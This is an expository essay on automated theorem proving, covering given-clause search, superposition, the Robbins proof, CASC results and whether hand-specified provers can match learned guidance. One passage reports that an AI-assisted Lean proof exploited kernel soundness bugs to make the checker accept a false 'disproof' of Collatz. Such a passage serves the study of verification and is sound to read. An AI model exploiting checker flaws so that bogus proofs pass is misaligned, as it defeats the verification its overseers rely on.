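# Can transparent formal reasoners keep up with learned systems on hard mathematics?

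## What makes a reasoner transparent, and what keeping up means

Automated theorem proving is the branch of computer science that builds programs to find mathematical proofs. A user gives the program some assumptions and a statement to prove, all in a formal language, and the program searches for a chain of logical steps from the assumptions to the statement. Researchers have built such programs since the 1950s. For most of that time, people wrote every part by hand, including the rules for choosing which step to try next. Trained models now make some of those choices, and large language models write whole proofs.

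A transparent reasoner is a proving program whose inference rules and search choices a person can read and predict. A trained network stores its preferences as numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Whether transparent reasoners can keep up with learned systems on hard mathematics is partly an engineering question, but it also matters for proposals to make AI safe by proof, which need some parts of a reasoning system, but not all, to be open to inspection.

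### Checker, search and guidance

A proving system does three jobs. The checker accepts or rejects a finished proof. The search generates candidate steps, and the guidance ranks them so that the search tries the promising ones first.

The best-known checkers are part of proof assistants, programs such as Lean and Isabelle that verify proofs people write in them. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), the record of a large collaboration in algebra, describes Lean's kernel, which checks every step against the rules of the logic, as the smallest and most trusted part of the system. The idea goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant of the 1970s. According to *50 years of proof assistants*, its designers protected the data type "theorem" so that a program could create a theorem only by applying inference rules to axioms or earlier theorems, however complicated the surrounding code became.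 In another tradition, a small independent program must be able to check each proof. *Generative Logic* (2025), which presents a deterministic reasoning engine, calls this requirement by its usual name, the de Bruijn criterion.

Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, observes that both designs ignore the high-level proof. A kernel's verdict doesn't depend on who or what found the proof, or on whether a mathematician could follow it. A learned system can therefore combine a transparent checker with an opaque guide. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, built such a system around general-purpose language models. The model edits a Lean file, and Lean compiles each edit and returns the errors and remaining goals. When the model submits the file, an external validator compares it with the original statement and rejects placeholders and added assumptions.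 After a rejection, the model condenses its transcript into notes and continues. Anyone can rerun the check, even though the model's reasons for trying one lemma before another can't be read off.

Kernels are small enough to inspect, but they can still contain bugs. The release notes of Lean (2026) for July 28 describe one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which every statement follows. Three days earlier, Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited the bug. Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account that they pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report. An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Lean's reference manual now lists five kernels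 that ship with the system and recommends running several on proofs that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement says what its writer meant. The Poincaré conjecture is true, but its formal statement in a public collection of problems left out a hypothesis, and Moalla and colleagues' system found a short disproof of that statement.

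### The given-clause loop

Search and guidance are easiest to see in an automated prover, a program that looks for proofs without human help. The leading example is Vampire. FORSYTE, a group that helps develop Vampire, reported in *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026) that the prover won every theorem-proving category at the yearly competition for such programs in July 2026.

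Vampire tries to prove a conjecture by contradiction. It adds the conjecture's negation to the axioms and rewrites everything as clauses, which are statements of the form "this or that or that". Then it saturates the set by deriving consequences until nothing new follows or it reaches the empty clause, which has no parts left and stands for a contradiction.

*Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (Suda, 2025) describes the standard procedure, the given-clause algorithm, using two sets of clauses. The passive set starts with all the input clauses, and the active set starts empty. On each turn, the prover moves one clause from the passive set to the active set, draws every inference that combines it with active clauses, and puts the conclusions in the passive set. The main choice left open is which passive clause to move.

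In practice, clause selection relies mainly on age, which favours the clauses that have waited longest, and weight, which favours clauses with few symbols. *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (2021) explains why both help. Selecting old clauses is fair to all clauses, while selecting small ones is a greedy strategy. It helps because small conclusions usually come from small premises, and the empty clause, which completes the proof, is the smallest.

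A toy problem shows the loop at work. Ada is a logician, the teacher of any logician is a logician, and logicians are patient. The conjecture is that Ada is patient. With the conjecture denied, the prover has four clauses (weight here counts symbols, leaving out "not" and "or"):

| Clause | In words | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| L(a) | Ada is a logician | 2 |
| ¬L(x) ∨ L(t(x)) | x is not a logician, or x's teacher is one | 5 |
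| ¬L(x) ∨ P(x) | x is not a logician, or x is patient | 4 |
| ¬P(a) | Ada is not patient | 2 |

One inference rule, resolution, is enough. When one clause contains a statement and another contains its denial, the prover cancels the pair and joins whatever remains, filling in x as needed. So L(a) and ¬L(x) ∨ P(x) together give P(a). To keep the run short, suppose that one of the two clauses must always have a single part, a restriction that loses no proofs on problems of this shape. Here is the loop under two selection rules, with ties going to the older clause:

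| Turn | Lightest first takes | and derives | Oldest first takes | and derives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L(a) | nothing | L(a) | nothing |
| 2 | ¬P(a) | nothing | ¬L(x) ∨ L(t(x)) | L(t(a)) |
| 3 | ¬L(x) ∨ P(x) | P(a), ¬L(a) | ¬L(x) ∨ P(x) | P(a) |
| 4 | P(a) | the empty clause | ¬P(a) | ¬L(a) |
| 5 | | | L(t(a)) | L(t(t(a))), P(t(a)) |
| 6 | | | P(a) | the empty clause |

Lightest first finishes in four turns and derives three clauses. Oldest first takes six turns and derives six clauses, because it uses the rule about teachers early and starts deriving facts about Ada's teacher and that teacher's teacher.

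The prover never finishes under a worse rule, which is to always take the clause it derived most recently, or the oldest input clause when there is none. It takes L(a), then the rule about teachers, then L(t(a)), then L(t(t(a))), and so on forever, without ever using the clause about patience. A queue ordered by age prevents this because the prover then reaches every clause after finitely many steps, as *Learning to Prove from Synthetic Theorems* (2020) notes. Provers therefore alternate between queues. *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection* gives ten clauses by weight for each one by age as a successful ratio.

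Real searches are far larger. Suda reports that Vampire can generate and evaluate thousands to millions of clauses within seconds. A perfect selection rule would choose only clauses that end up in the proof, as choosing the lightest clause first happened to do in the Ada example. Computing such a rule in general would amount to finding the proof, so designers settle for rules that choose reasonably well and quickly.

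### Five grades of guidance

A prover can select clauses using anything from a fixed recipe to a large trained model. Hand-set rules are the oldest method. Prover9, an automated prover, follows a fixed cycle of nine selection steps that begins with the oldest clause available, according to *Proof Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving* (2018). Users of E, another automated prover, can write their own rules on the command line. *Extending E Prover with Similarity Based Clause Selection Strategies* (2016) describes a rule that performs well by discounting symbols that appear in the conjecture. With a discount of one half, P(a) in the toy problem would weigh 1 and L(t(a)) would weigh 2.5, so the prover would favour clauses about Ada's patience over clauses about the teachers.

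Tuning a reasoner's settings on data keeps its rules readable and lets a program choose among them. Vampire has more than 200 options, and a strategy is one complete setting of them. *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called Spider, which tries random strategies on training problems and keeps those that complement each other. Vampire then runs the chosen strategies in sequence, as a portfolio. Anyone can read the schedule, but a particular setting may be there only because it once solved a problem.

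A small, readable learned model goes further and fits the ranking itself to earlier proofs. For example, a formula could score each clause on a dozen features, such as its age, weight and number of variables, with a coefficient for each feature fitted to past runs. A person can still see from the twelve numbers why one clause ranked above another.

Neural guidance replaces the formula with a network. *Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (Chvalovský, Suda and Urban, 2026) tests a network with about 250,000 trained weights inside Vampire. Language models that write proofs, like those in h1, are furthest from the formula, with the same model both proposing the steps and choosing among them.

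Specified search is search guided only by hand-written rules and readable settings. It includes the hand-set rules and the tuned portfolios. The rest is learned guidance. Guidance can be learned without being opaque, as the twelve-coefficient formula shows.

### Transparency as a matter of degree

Vampire prints proofs that a person can follow. Bártek and colleagues show a proof that the sums of two lists of numbers add up to the sum of the joined list. It has 19 numbered lines, each with the rule behind it and, for derived lines, the earlier lines it rests on. The search that leads to a proof is much harder to follow. Reading a million clauses at one per second would take more than eleven days without sleep, and the reader might still not see why the search succeeded.

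Prediction is harder still. Given a written rule and the current clauses, a person can work out which clause the prover will take next, but it is harder to tell whether the whole run will succeed. Bártek and colleagues call Vampire's behaviour so chaotic that even experts' hunches about which options suit a problem often fail. Under a strict reading of "predict", the strongest specified search is already only partly transparent.

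Specified search gives a person the reason for each step and a record to replay, though not much foresight. "It was the lightest clause available" fully explains a choice, and the same rule explains the next one. The neural guides for Vampire are also open to inspection, since they take up about a megabyte and a patient person could compute any score by hand, but their 250,000 numbers don't provide a comparable reason. When Chvalovský and colleagues examined individual runs to find out why their guides did badly on unfamiliar kinds of problem, they found no single dominant explanation.

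### What counts as competitive

A prover is competitive if it solves about as many problems as its best rival on the same problem set, with comparable time and hardware. The yearly CASC competition applies much the same standard. *The CADE ATP System Competition* lists its measures as the number of problems solved with an acceptable solution and the average time taken, within set time limits.

Other measures are just as reasonable, and they can reverse the order. Someone waiting at a proof assistant cares about problems solved in seconds. A mathematician with one stubborn question can leave a machine running for days. Headlines go to the hardest single problem, while anyone choosing a general tool wants a wide range of mathematics. The following figures are invented, for two provers on 1,000 problems, 100 from each of ten fields:

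| Measure | Prover A | Prover B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved within ten seconds each | 600 | 450 |
| Solved eventually | 700 | 760 |
| Hardest problem solved: how many of 20 other provers fail on it | 20 | 17 |
| Fields with at least half the problems solved | 6 | 10 |

Prover A is fast and very strong in six fields, while Prover B is slower but decent in every field. Which one is ahead depends entirely on the measure used to compare them.

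Real systems behave like this too. When Chvalovský and colleagues added neurally guided strategies to a Vampire portfolio, it solved 12.2% more problems at a limit of about ten seconds but only 4.1% more in the long run. Guides trained on one problem collection mostly did worse than Vampire's default on the others.

Comparable time and hardware are harder to ensure when language models are involved. Researchers commonly report how many problems a system solves in one attempt, but Moalla and colleagues point out that the amount of work in an attempt can vary widely. One attempt by Goedel-Architect, which draws up a plan and hands the lemmas to separate agents, allows up to 16 revisions of the plan. One attempt by AxProverBase, a simpler loop, allows 50 rounds of work. Even with the same model, a unit of output text can cost a hundred times as much as a unit of stored input. Moalla and colleagues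 therefore compare dollars per problem, with failures included. This puts language-model systems on one scale, but adding Vampire would require putting a price on processor time.

### Two expectations

Experience in other areas of computing supports opposite forecasts about whether transparent reasoners can keep up. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform the alternatives by a large margin. Researchers who build their own knowledge of a field into a program get a quick improvement and then a plateau, while methods that can use more computation keep improving as it gets cheaper. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed twenty years later, and Sutton sees the same pattern in speech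 recognition and computer vision. Applied to theorem proving, his argument suggests that trained guides will overtake the selection rules that experts have refined by hand.

Sutton names two methods that scale with computation, search and learning, and adds that learning played no big role in the 1997 chess program. That program resembles Vampire more than a language model. Sutton criticizes built-in human knowledge, and a modern prover has a good deal of it, but the prover works mainly by the kind of search he praises. His argument therefore does not imply that Vampire will lose to learned systems.

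Moalla and colleagues tested the argument inside formal proving. Using the same language model as Goedel-Architect, their plain loop solved 598 of 672 undergraduate competition problems with one run per problem. Goedel-Architect solved 597 with four runs and informal proofs to start from, and cost an estimated $1.47 per problem, compared with $1.08 for the plain loop. The hand-designed workflow that lost its advantage was built around a language model, so the result is little evidence about hand-designed provers. Human design still mattered. Other simple loops did much worse, and the efficiency of the interface to Lean largely determined cost and success.

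The contrary forecast starts from the exactness of logic. The rules of a formal domain are fully known, so a better algorithm can exploit structure that is really there, and faster machines do not make it obsolete. SAT solvers, which decide whether a formula of true-or-false variables can come out true, provide the best evidence. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran old and new solvers on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019, with 200 problems and 900 seconds for each. The numbers solved were:

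| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old machine solved slightly more problems than old solvers on the new machine. Twenty years of hardware improvements let Grasp solve three more problems and the modern solvers about 80 to 120 more, so better algorithms also made better use of the faster machine. The advances of those decades included simplifying the formula before and during the search, discarding stored clauses aggressively and restarting often, all of which a person can read in the code.

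Fichte and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for other problem sets. Their problems came from competitions held years after the old solvers appeared, which may have favoured the new ones. They also compared better algorithms only with faster hardware, not with trained guides. Sutton could accept all the results in the table, since a better general search method is a good way to use computation. The disagreement is only about guidance, and whether preferences that people write down can keep up with preferences fitted to millions of past choices. If Sutton is right, the lead of trained guides should widen as computation grows, which can be checked against the record.

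## 1956 to 1996: hand-designed search, up to the Robbins problem

The Logic Theorist, one of the first programs to prove theorems, used rules of thumb similar to a person's. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote it at the end of 1955, and in January 1956 Simon told a class that they had invented a thinking machine. The program proved several theorems of elementary logic from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. According to Beeson's *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, the three saw no hope in searching systematically from the axioms, which they called the "British Museum" algorithm because it was like examining everything in the museum to find one item.

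Within a few years, a systematic search program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 400 theorems of pure predicate logic in *Principia*. Beeson reports that later programs modelled on human thought could not compete with algorithmic search, as we would expect from Sutton's argument. But searching every possible proof still took too much computation. Over the next three decades, researchers made systematic programs faster mainly by finding kinds of inference that a prover could skip and still prove the same theorems.

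### Unification and resolution

A clause with a variable stands for infinitely many statements. In the problem about Ada, "x is not a logician, or x is patient" covers Ada, her teacher, that teacher's teacher and so on. A program that fills in x before it starts reasoning has to guess which of these to try.

Unification replaces the guess with a calculation. It takes two expressions and finds the most general values of their variables that make them identical. Beeson gives the example of f(x, g(x)) and f(g(c), z), where x and z are variables. The program compares the two from left to right. Both start with f. Their first arguments are x and g(c), so the program sets x to g(c) everywhere, which turns g(x) into g(g(c)). The second arguments are now g(g(c)) and z, so the program sets z to g(g(c)), and the expressions match. Unification fails if two different fixed symbols are in the same position,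 or if a variable would have to contain itself, as when x is compared with g(x).

In 1965 J. Alan Robinson used unification to fill in the variables in resolution, the cancelling rule from the Ada example. He proved that this rule, together with a step that merges matching parts of one clause, is refutation-complete: from any contradictory set of clauses, some series of steps leads to the empty clause. A prover that eventually gets to every clause will therefore find any contradiction. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this is not a decision procedure. When a conjecture does not follow from the axioms, the search may never stop.

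Finding a proof could also take a very long time. A derived clause contains everything in its parent clauses except the cancelled pair, so clauses tend to grow. Robinson's paper included a partial remedy, subsumption, which deletes a clause when a more general one is present. For example, a prover that has "everyone is patient" can discard "Ada is patient or Ada is tall". According to Bonacina's *Set of Support, Demodulation, Paramodulation* (2022), Larry Wos, who headed the theorem-proving group at Argonne National Laboratory, considered subsumption a more important contribution than resolution itself.

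Wos's set-of-support strategy excluded inferences that use the axioms alone. Axioms are normally consistent with each other, so any contradiction has to involve the denied conjecture. Under this restriction, the prover derives nothing about teachers and completes the proof about Ada in two steps. "Ada is not patient" gives "Ada is not a logician", which contradicts the first axiom.

### Replacing equals by equals

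Most of mathematics uses equations, and resolution handled them badly. Early provers treated equality as one more relation and added axioms for it, including, for each function, an axiom that equal arguments give equal values. Bonacina reports that these axioms were so general that resolution usually produced an unmanageable number of clauses from them.

Wos and George Robinson (not the inventor of resolution) replaced nearly all of these axioms with one rule, paramodulation. If one clause contains the equation s = t, and another contains a term that unifies with s, the prover may replace that term with t. The rule allowed far too many steps. The prover could use an equation in either direction, and it could apply every equation at every variable, since a variable unifies with anything. In *Paramodulation and Set of Support*, Wos and Robinson (1968) could guarantee completeness only for theories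 with extra axioms of the form f(x) = f(x), and left open whether provers needed them.

A companion rule called demodulation rewrote a clause and discarded the original. Wos allowed it only when the new version had fewer symbols, which guaranteed that rewriting would stop. But symbol counts were a crude guide. The expression x·(y+z) has five symbols and x·y + x·z has seven, so demodulation could factor an expression but never multiply it out. Both sides of the associative law have five symbols, so demodulation couldn't use that law.

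Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix published a better method in 1970. They fixed an ordering in which no term can keep getting smaller forever, and turned each equation into a rule for replacing its larger side with its smaller one. Their procedure, completion, then looks for terms to which two rules apply and adds a new equation if the results differ. They called this overlapping step superposition. It is a restricted form of paramodulation, which they had not heard of.

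### A worked example

Here are three axioms for groups, where i(x) is the inverse of x and e is the identity:

1. (x·y)·z = x·(y·z)
2. i(x)·x = e
3. e·x = x

The goal is to derive i(x)·(x·y) = y, which lets an inverse cancel inside a longer product.

The ordering comes first. A simple version of Knuth and Bendix's ordering counts symbols, ignoring parentheses. The side with more symbols is larger, provided no variable occurs more often on the other side. (Otherwise, substituting a long expression for that variable could reverse the comparison.) If two products tie, the ordering compares their first factors, then their second factors if the first are the same. Equation 2 has four symbols on the left and one on the right, and equation 3 has three and one. Equation 1 has five on each side, but the first factor on the left, x·y, is larger than the first factor on the right, x. All three equations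 therefore become left-to-right rules.

The prover looks for overlaps by unifying the left side of one rule with part of the left side of another. The left side of rule 1 contains x·y. The left side of rule 2 is i(w)·w, with its variable renamed to avoid a clash with rule 1. These unify when x is i(w) and y is w, so both rules apply to the term (i(w)·w)·z. Rule 1 turns it into i(w)·(w·z). Rule 2 turns it into e·z, which rule 3 shortens to z. Both results equal the original term, so i(w)·(w·z) = z. Renaming the variables gives i(x)·(x·y) = y. This equation has six symbols on the left and one on the right, so it becomes a fourth rule, also running from left to right.

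The axioms have only two other overlaps, and both lead nowhere:

| Rules | Term to which both apply | One result, simplified | The other, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (i(w)·w)·z | i(w)·(w·z) | z |
| 1 and 3 | (e·w)·z | w·z | w·z |
| 1 and a copy of itself | ((u·v)·w)·z | u·(v·(w·z)) | u·(v·(w·z)) |

Unrestricted paramodulation allows many more combinations. A prover could apply either side of any equation to any matching part of another, including variables. This gives 83 ways to combine the same three axioms, even excluding cases where an equation matches a copy of itself exactly. Some of these lead to endless rewriting. For example, equation 3 used backwards turns x into e·x, then e·(e·x), and so on.

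Completion tries to produce a set of rules under which two terms are equal exactly when they reduce to the same form, as *Superposition as a logical glue* (2011) explains. For groups, it stops with ten rules. A program can then test whether an equation holds in all groups just by simplifying both sides and comparing the results.

The original procedure failed on equations like x+y = y+x. Neither side can count as larger, because swapping x and y would reverse the order. In the late 1980s two groups of researchers independently found a way to handle such equations, according to Bonacina and Stickel's preface *In Memory of William W. McCune (1953–2011)* (2013). Their provers keep such an equation and apply it only to particular terms that it makes smaller. If b is larger than a, the prover may replace b+a with a+b, but not the reverse.

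Around 1990 Leo Bachmair and Harald Ganzinger extended the ordering from terms to whole clauses. In their superposition calculus, the prover works only on the largest parts of clauses, replaces only the larger sides of equations, and never rewrites at a variable. It can apply all these restrictions together, and delete redundant clauses during the search, without losing completeness. The provers Vampire and E still use this calculus.

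The restrictions remove inferences that are provably unnecessary for reaching a contradiction, while clause selection guides the search by ranking what remains. A neural network that selects clauses inside Vampire therefore starts from a search that people had already narrowed by hand, and only the improvement over Vampire's ordinary selection rules is due to learning.

### The Robbins problem

The best-known success of this line of work concerned Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 the mathematician Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to define it. With + for "or" and n for "not", they are the commutative and associative laws for + and the following equation:

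n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

Soon afterwards Herbert Robbins conjectured that a slightly simpler equation could take its place:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Algebras that satisfy the Robbins equation and the two laws became known as Robbins algebras, and the question was whether all of them are Boolean. Neither Robbins nor Huntington could settle it. The logician Alfred Tarski gave it to many students and colleagues, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*. All finite Robbins algebras are Boolean, so listing small cases could not produce a counterexample.

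In the early 1980s Steve Winker proved that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it contains two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, says that Winker did this by hand, using insight from theorem-prover searches. Winker's result made the problem easier, because it was now enough to show that every Robbins algebra contains such a pair.

William McCune, who worked with Wos at Argonne, had already written Otter, a prover released in 1988 that combined the laboratory's methods with completion. For the Robbins problem he wrote another prover, EQP, which handles only equations. Its main advantage was its treatment of the commutative and associative laws. Those laws allow 120 ways of writing a sum of four different terms, and a prover that treats each as a separate expression repeats a lot of work. EQP stored every sum in one standard form and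 built the two laws into unification.

This made unification much more complicated, since two expressions could now match in an enormous number of ways. McCune added a heuristic that kept only the simplest matches, and in some cases a pair of equations that would have produced millions of inferences produced only tens. Unlike the restrictions in the superposition calculus, this heuristic was not guaranteed to leave any path to a proof.

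EQP found the missing step on October 10, 1996, after running for about eight days on an RS/6000 workstation processor with about 30 megabytes of memory. The proof was fifteen lines long. During the run, EQP discarded equations with a weight above 70 and selected light and old pairs of equations equally often. It also used basic paramodulation, which forbids rewriting inside terms that earlier unifications introduced. Beeson says the job was running in the background and nobody noticed that it had succeeded until a day later.

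To verify the result, McCune used EQP's proof to guide Otter to another proof of the same theorem, because EQP couldn't yet write out its proofs in full detail. Otter produced a detailed record, and a very simple program, short enough for a person to inspect, checked each step. People also checked the proof by hand. Grabowski (2001), in *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras*, later formalized a version in the proof assistant Mizar.

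### How much of it was automatic

McCune did not know the solution in advance, and EQP chose every inference by written rules, but he had a large say in which rules it followed. *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (Marciszewski, 1997) quotes him as saying that the work was more than a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button". He ran the program, looked at the output, adjusted the settings and ran it again. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics puts the total at fourteen multi-day searches and about five weeks of processor time. McCune had also practised on easier problems. *33 Basic Test Problems* (McCune, 1997), written while the Robbins problem was still open, compares several strategies on 33 equational theorems.

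On the scale of guidance, EQP used hand-set rules and contained no trained model. McCune learned by trial and error which settings worked better, much as Spider later did automatically for Vampire, and he put the results into a few settings that anyone can read.

Winker's reduction was another human contribution, though perhaps not an essential one, since EQP derived the Huntington equation directly in later searches. Some people wondered whether mathematicians had given the problem their best effort, but Beeson notes that Tarski had studied it and that none of these critics could find a proof.

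The problem also suited the program unusually well. It consists of three short equations, which can be worked on without knowing what + and n mean. The proof required no new definitions, no induction and no results from other parts of mathematics. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, mathematicians and logicians studied EQP's proofs carefully but gained little insight into the problem, and as of 2000 all known proofs were based on EQP's.

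### What people expected next

Simon had predicted in 1956 that within ten years a computer would prove a new mathematical theorem. This came true in a weak sense in 1966, when a user of the interactive prover SAM noticed that an equation it had derived answered a related open question. The Robbins proof, thirty years later, was a much clearer case. It reached the front page of the *New York Times*, which reported that the computer had "got a toehold into pure mathematics". Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* objected to the claim that earlier computer proofs had been easy, and said that the theorem had no known practical applications.

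Computers made little further progress in proving new theorems over the next few years. Beeson estimated that, by 2003, they had found the first proofs of fewer than 100 theorems. He judged them to be at about the level of a first-year undergraduate and expected that reaching the level of a new doctoral student would take at least a generation of work.

In one of his examples, a master's student went through about 150 ring theory exercises in a standard algebra textbook and found that only 14 could be written directly in the language of a prover like Otter. Otter could prove all 14. Most of the others involved whole numbers, arbitrary subsets or maps between rings, which the simple axioms for rings cannot express, so a better rule for choosing clauses would not have helped with them.

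Argonne ended its automated reasoning programme in 2006. McCune moved to the University of New Mexico and went on developing Prover9, Otter's successor. A 2009 version of Prover9 still runs in CASC every year as a fixed point for measuring progress (Sutcliffe, 2026, *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*).

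## 1996 to 2025: the yearly competition between automated provers

Two researchers held the first competition between automated provers on August 1, 1996, ten weeks before EQP found its proof. The supervising panel consisted of researchers who had no prover in the event (Suttner and Sutcliffe, 1996, *The CADE-13 ATP System Competition*). The competition, now called CASC, has taken place every year since, and no other benchmark has compared provers for as long. Sutcliffe and Urban counted 27 systems and variants in 2015 (*The CADE-25 Automated Theorem Proving System Competition*), and Sutcliffe counted 19 in 2025 (2026, *The CADE-30 Automated Theorem Proving System Competition*).

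### The rules

Most of the problems come from TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), a public library. Its maintainers rate each problem's difficulty based on which provers have solved it, from 0.00 (easy) to 1.00 (solved by no prover). CASC's rules for 2025 admit problems rated from 0.21 to 0.99. Sutcliffe explains in the 2026 proceedings that these limits exclude problems that nearly every system or no system would solve, because such problems don't help distinguish between the entrants. A problem becomes eligible when a prover first solves it and its rating falls below 1.00, and it drops out again once most provers can solve it.

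The organizers alter each problem before giving it to the provers. They remove the comments, shuffle the formulas, and swap the two sides of some equations and some "and" and "or" statements. This stops a prover from benefiting from the order in which someone wrote the axioms. The 2025 rules do not mention renaming the symbols.

In most divisions, a prover gets at least two minutes per problem and may use all eight cores of the processor. One division uses problems from Sledgehammer, a tool that sends goals from the proof assistant Isabelle to automated provers. That division's limit is between 15 and 90 seconds of processor time, about as long as Sledgehammer can usefully give one attempt.

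CASC ranks entrants by the number of problems for which they print an acceptable proof or, when the conjecture is false, a model (a situation where the axioms hold and the conjecture does not). Only one division, for problems that a program can reduce to true-or-false variables, counts answers without a proof or model. The main first-order division has ranked entrants on proofs alone since 2013, when the organizers also dropped most problems already in clause form, calling that format "the assembly language of ATP". Before each competition, the organizers run every prover on false statements and send back any that "proves" one.

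Entrants may tune their provers and use machine learning, but the techniques must be general. A prover may not store information about individual problems or their solutions, and its developers must explain any training they did. To discourage tuning for known problems, the organizers try to take up to half of each problem set from a new version of the library, which they release only after the competition has started. They often have too few new problems. The main first-order division had none in 2024 and 43 out of 500 in 2025.

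### The results

The table gives the winner and the runner-up in selected divisions, with the number of problems in parentheses. The figures for 2001 and 2002, and those for problems reducible to true-or-false variables, count problems solved. All other figures count accepted proofs or models. A dash means the division did not run.

| Division | 2001 | 2002 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
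| General clause problems | E-SETHEO 93, Vampire 93 (120) | Vampire 158, E-SETHEO 145 (175) | – | – | – |
| First-order theorems | E-SETHEO 75, Vampire 71 (90) | Vampire 55, E-SETHEO 46 (70) | Vampire 451, E 393 (500) | Vampire 471, E 370 (500) | Vampire 455, E 364 (500) |
| Equations only | Waldmeister 69, E 43 (90) | Waldmeister 70, E-SETHEO 40 (70) | Twee 258, Vampire 255 (300) | Vampire 265, Twee 256 (300) | Vampire 263, Twee 258 (300) |
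| Reducible to true-or-false variables | E-SETHEO 49, PizEAndSATO 41 (50) | E-SETHEO 60, Gandalf 58 (70) | – | – | Vampire 186, iProver 168 (200) |
| Higher-order theorems | – | – | Vampire 452, Zipperposition 440 (500) | Vampire 463, Zipperposition 433 (500) | Vampire 439, E 374 (500) |
| Theorems with arithmetic | – | – | Vampire 154, cvc5 144 (200) | Vampire 164, cvc5 151 (200) | Vampire 127, iProver 68 (150) |
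| False conjectures, with types | – | – | Vampire 87, cvc5 58 (150) | iProver 85, no other models (150) | Vampire 110, iProver 86 (150) |
| Sledgehammer problems | – | – | E 467, Zipperposition 462 (1,000) | Vampire 463, E 429 (1,000) | Vampire 434, E 429 (1,000) |
| Problems set by the entrants | – | – | – | Vampire 59, CSI_E 43 (80) | Vampire 69, E 42 (101) |

Vampire won the first-order division every year from 2002 to 2025. In the equational division, Waldmeister, a specialist prover built on Knuth-Bendix completion, won every time the division was ranked between 1997 and 2014. Twee, another equation specialist, still finished ahead of Vampire there in 2023.

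Some of the margins depend on which provers could output a proof. In 2025 Zipperposition solved 415 higher-order problems, more than E, but none of its proofs counted. In 2024, according to TPTP's result page, Vampire identified 107 false conjectures but got no credit for models, so iProver won with 85. cvc5, which had placed second in arithmetic for two years, ran only as an unranked demonstration in 2025 and solved 108 problems to iProver's 74.

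TU Wien Informatics' *VAMPIRE Proves Itself* (2025) reports that Vampire won all eight divisions in 2025, the first clean sweep in the competition's history. The university, where many of Vampire's developers work, added that the prover had solved more problems than all other competing systems combined. TPTP's result table contradicts this. Vampire solved 2,097 problems across the eight divisions, while E solved 1,540 and iProver 934, a total of 2,474 for those two alone. If only accepted proofs and models count, the two still lead by 2,203 to 2,083. The statement is true of two divisions, arithmetic and Sledgehammer, where Vampire had only one ranked opponent. TU Wien may have meant distinct problems, counting each one once however many rivals solved it, but the table does not show which problems each prover solved.

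Two of the wins in Vampire's sweep were also narrow, by five problems out of 1,000 on the Sledgehammer set and by five out of 300 on equations. E solved 36 Sledgehammer problems that no other prover solved, so a user who ran both would have solved many more than with either one alone.

### Measuring progress when the problems change

Vampire solved 90% of the general clause problems in 2002 and 91% of the first-order theorems in 2025. These figures can't measure progress, because problems leave the competition as provers learn to solve them. CASC therefore runs the previous year's winners again, unchanged and unranked, alongside the 2009 version of Prover9. These are their results on first-order theorems, out of 500:

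| Year | Winner | Previous year's winner | Prover9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 451 (Vampire 4.8) | 448 (Vampire 4.7) | 127 |
| 2024 | 471 (Vampire 4.9) | 370 (Vampire 4.8) | 131 |
| 2025 | 455 (Vampire 5.0) | 466 (Vampire 4.9) | 119 |

The two yardsticks give conflicting evidence about whether the problems were much harder in 2024. Vampire 4.8 solved 451 in 2023 but only 370 in 2024, while Prover9 did slightly better in 2024. The rating rule may explain part of this difference. When developers submit a new version early, problems that only this version can solve become eligible. These problems lower the older Vampire's score but make little difference to Prover9's, because Prover9 would usually have failed on problems that hard anyway.

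The previous winner, Vampire 4.9, came out ahead in 2025. It also beat its successor on higher-order theorems, Sledgehammer problems and problems set by entrants, though by at most seven problems in each. The new version's clearest gain was in arithmetic, where it solved 131 problems and Vampire 4.9 solved 123.

The improvement is easier to see over a longer period. Otter, which had helped to check the Robbins proof, ran in the early competitions. According to TPTP, it solved 31 of the 120 general clause problems in 2001, when the two leaders each solved 93, and 60 of 175 in 2002, when Vampire solved 158. Otter's successor, Prover9, is now further behind. In TPTP's figures, the winner solved 3.6 times as many problems as Prover9 in 2023 and 3.8 times as many in 2025. These ratios cover only problems of medium and high difficulty, because the set no longer includes the easy ones, which Prover9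 can also solve.

Some of that lead comes from extra hardware, because Prover9 uses only one core. But in 2025 Vampire solved 183 first-order problems before making any real use of additional cores, well above Prover9's total of 119.

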